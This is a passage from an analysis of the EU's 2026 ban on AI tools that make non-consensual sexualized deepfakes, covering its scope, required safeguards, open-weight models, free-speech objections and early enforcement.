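
The person depicted doesn't have to be famous, and the picture doesn't have to match their real body. Under the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, a depiction is realistic if it shows a person in a credible, lifelike way, even if the setting is absurd. The TAKE IT DOWN Act instead covers a generated picture only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from an authentic one.

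Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban doesn't cover a realistic picture that reveals none of these and shows no sexual act. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the Grok pictures that caused public outrage included fakes of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Such a picture would probably still be lawful under the new rule. Seck and Maier warned about this gap in March, before the EU settled the final text. The ban also doesn't cover a picture that removes a woman's hijab, or one that shows the classmate in handcuffs.

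It also does not apply to an edit that leaves the level of exposure and the sexual activity unchanged, such as brightening the background of an existing nude photo. A provider could compare nudity scores before and after the edit to help apply this rule, although the scores alone would not detect a change from one sexual act to another.

Whether the ban covers the boy himself is less clear. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that private individuals may no longer use AI to make such material. But the ban on use applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activities. The 2026 regulation did not change that definition. Regulators might decide that making abusive pictures of someone else is not a purely personal activity. If they don't, the classmate would have to rely on national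 criminal law against the boy, and the EU ban would mainly affect the company whose tool he used.

### Tools made for abuse and tools merely capable of it

A law against tools advertised for abuse would be easy to avoid, since none of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues examined mentioned nudification in its description. But extending the ban to every tool capable of abuse would forbid ordinary photo editors.

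The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that the law should target systems that allow such content without reasonable safeguards. It objected to holding a company responsible for every conceivable use of its product. The final text largely follows this approach. A company may not offer a system in the EU if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate.

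The next table applies these rules to several cases involving the classmate. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on them.

| What a company or developer offers | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A website built to undress people in uploaded photos | Yes, because of its purpose |
| A general photo editor that regularly undresses people on request | Yes, if its safeguards are inadequate |
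| The same editor with strong filters that one user defeats | Probably not, if the provider responds to the failure |
| A finished open-weight program that undresses people as released | Probably |
| Model weights alone, without a program to run them | Unclear |
| An add-on that draws the classmate only in ordinary clothes | Probably not on its own |

The ban therefore applies to hosted general-purpose editors such as Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, but doesn't forbid them outright. Before it applied, Sadia Berdaï, who works for Luxembourg's data protection authority, said the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology itself, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

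The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, trained refusals, filters on prompts and results, limits on use, detection of abuse and a way to report it. None of these requires a list of names. A provider doesn't have to adopt all of them, but those it chooses must match the state of the art, suit the system and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

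The law sets no acceptable failure rate. If a provider's filters blocked 96.1% of abusive results, the rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT Images 2.0, they would still let through 3,900 of every 100,000. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" forbidden material, but the recitals also allow measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a provider can't be certain that blocking 96.1% would be enough.

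Seck and Maier accept that no safeguard can prevent every forbidden image, but they wanted the law to require detailed explanations of how safeguards work, which independent experts could check. The new prohibition contains no such duty to publish test results. A regulator may be able to obtain them, but the classmate still can't compare two editors' failure rates before deciding whom to complain about.

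The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply and invited comments until 8 January 2027. According to the Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, the draft guidelines explain how the prohibitions work and add to the Commission's existing guidelines on forbidden AI practices. Such guidelines don't bind courts, but companies can learn from them how regulators are likely to read words such as "adequate".

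### Open-weight models and add-ons

The AI Act exempts some open-source software, but Alexandersson notes that the exemption doesn't extend to practices the Act forbids. Someone who turns a general model into a finished nudification system and offers it to others may therefore be breaking the law even if the download is free. He is less certain that the ban covers people who distribute only the weights, because the Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, and weights need other software to work.

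The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" is also hard to apply. Suppose a developer removes an editing model's ability to generate nudity before releasing it, and a stranger restores that ability with a small add-on. If training the add-on counts as a significant modification, the developer has a good defence. But once the stranger has shared the file, thousands of users can combine it with the model without training anything. The law doesn't specify whether regulators should consider how hard the add-on was to make or how easy it is to install.

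The recitals take into account how a model was released when they discuss corrections. This is fair to developers, who can't recall weights from people's computers, but it means lower legal expectations for correcting the models that victims are least protected against.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when someone combines a harmless-looking add-on that reproduces the classmate's likeness with a general model that can draw nudity. The user who combines them may commit a crime under national law, but it is much harder to show that the person who shared the add-on offered a system intended for nudification, especially if they gave it away and were not acting as a business.

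### Objections about speech, consent and proof

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, has objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the NO FAKES proposal. It argues that TAKE IT DOWN's removal rules could apply to lawful content, such as satire, journalism or consensual pornography. A platform has 48 hours to act and faces penalties for leaving an image up, so it has a strong reason to remove the image without checking. Someone could exploit this by falsely reporting a picture they want to suppress.

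The short deadline also helps the classmate, because a careful three-week review would come too late if a fake of her were spreading at school. A platform could hide the reported picture immediately and let the uploader challenge the decision, with penalties for people who knowingly file false reports. That would answer part of the EFF's objection without making her wait, although a political satire hidden for the last two days of an election campaign would still lose most of its value.

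The EFF's case against NO FAKES is stronger because that proposal covers far more than intimate images. A broad right over realistic replicas can conflict with parody and political comment even if the law makes exceptions for them, because a platform may remove a video rather than judge whether an exception applies. The EU ban creates less of this risk because it applies to tools and covers only realistic intimate material. The regulation's drafters cite these limits as reasons the interference with free expression is justified.

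According to Attack of the Fanboy, the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz argues that requiring the person to be identifiable makes cases harder for victims, who may have to show that the picture depicts them. The researcher Silvia Semenzin thinks that people who create or share such images should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they never gave it.

The regulation partly meets Semenzin's demand. If a system is intended for intimate images, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box ticked by the uploader would probably not qualify. Regulators can also test a tool on pictures of consenting adults or study its design, so they can act without a complaint from the classmate. Luna Sanz's concern still applies when the classmate complains about a particular picture. If her face is blurred but her friends recognise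 her tattoo and bedroom, she may need their testimony to show that she is identifiable, and collecting it means showing or describing the picture to them.

Seck and Maier warn that identity checks used to prove consent create privacy risks, especially for sex workers. Those risks are a good reason to limit what sites for intimate images store, but they don't justify letting the sites take an uploader's word that the person shown consented.

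In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the European digital rights network EDRi says EU legislators rushed the prohibitions and inserted them through the wrong process, although the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of forbidden practices. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, defends the decision to act in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). He says the Commission lacked sufficient tools and perhaps determination, so he wanted to ban the technology behind the abuse. His reasons explain the urgency, but the uncertainty about safeguards and bare weights suggests that EDRi's complaint has some merit.

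### Fines and the first days of enforcement

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two amounts. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, and losing access to its customers might be a stronger deterrent.

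App stores and search engines control much of that access. On the first day, the Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times (2026). It asked how they prevented nudification apps from spreading, whether they had assessed the risk of gender-based violence, and what they did to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests came about three months after AI Forensics published a report on such apps and their advertisements. In them, the Commission did not order any removals or find that a company had broken the law.

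Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable that day, UA.News reports, citing Politico and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. So most of these sites had not blocked European visitors in advance, although the EU had published the law in July. The count is from the first day, so it can't show whether enforcement will work.

Eighty-one members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to check whether such apps were still available and to investigate AI providers, platforms, app stores and advertising services that broke the rules. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wanted payment services included. Large intermediaries are easier to find than an anonymous website operator and have more to lose from a fine or an investigation.

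National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office. The AI Office handles certain systems, including those built into very large platforms, so it would probably be responsible for Grok on X. A national regulator would usually handle a small independent nudification site. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing these regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not done so, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

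The classmate can complain to the responsible authority or go to court herself. A complaint may achieve little if her country has no regulator yet, and going to court takes time and money. The ban is also harder to enforce against operators outside the EU. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, still expects the ban to make this material harder to create and to push large companies to think more about safeguards.
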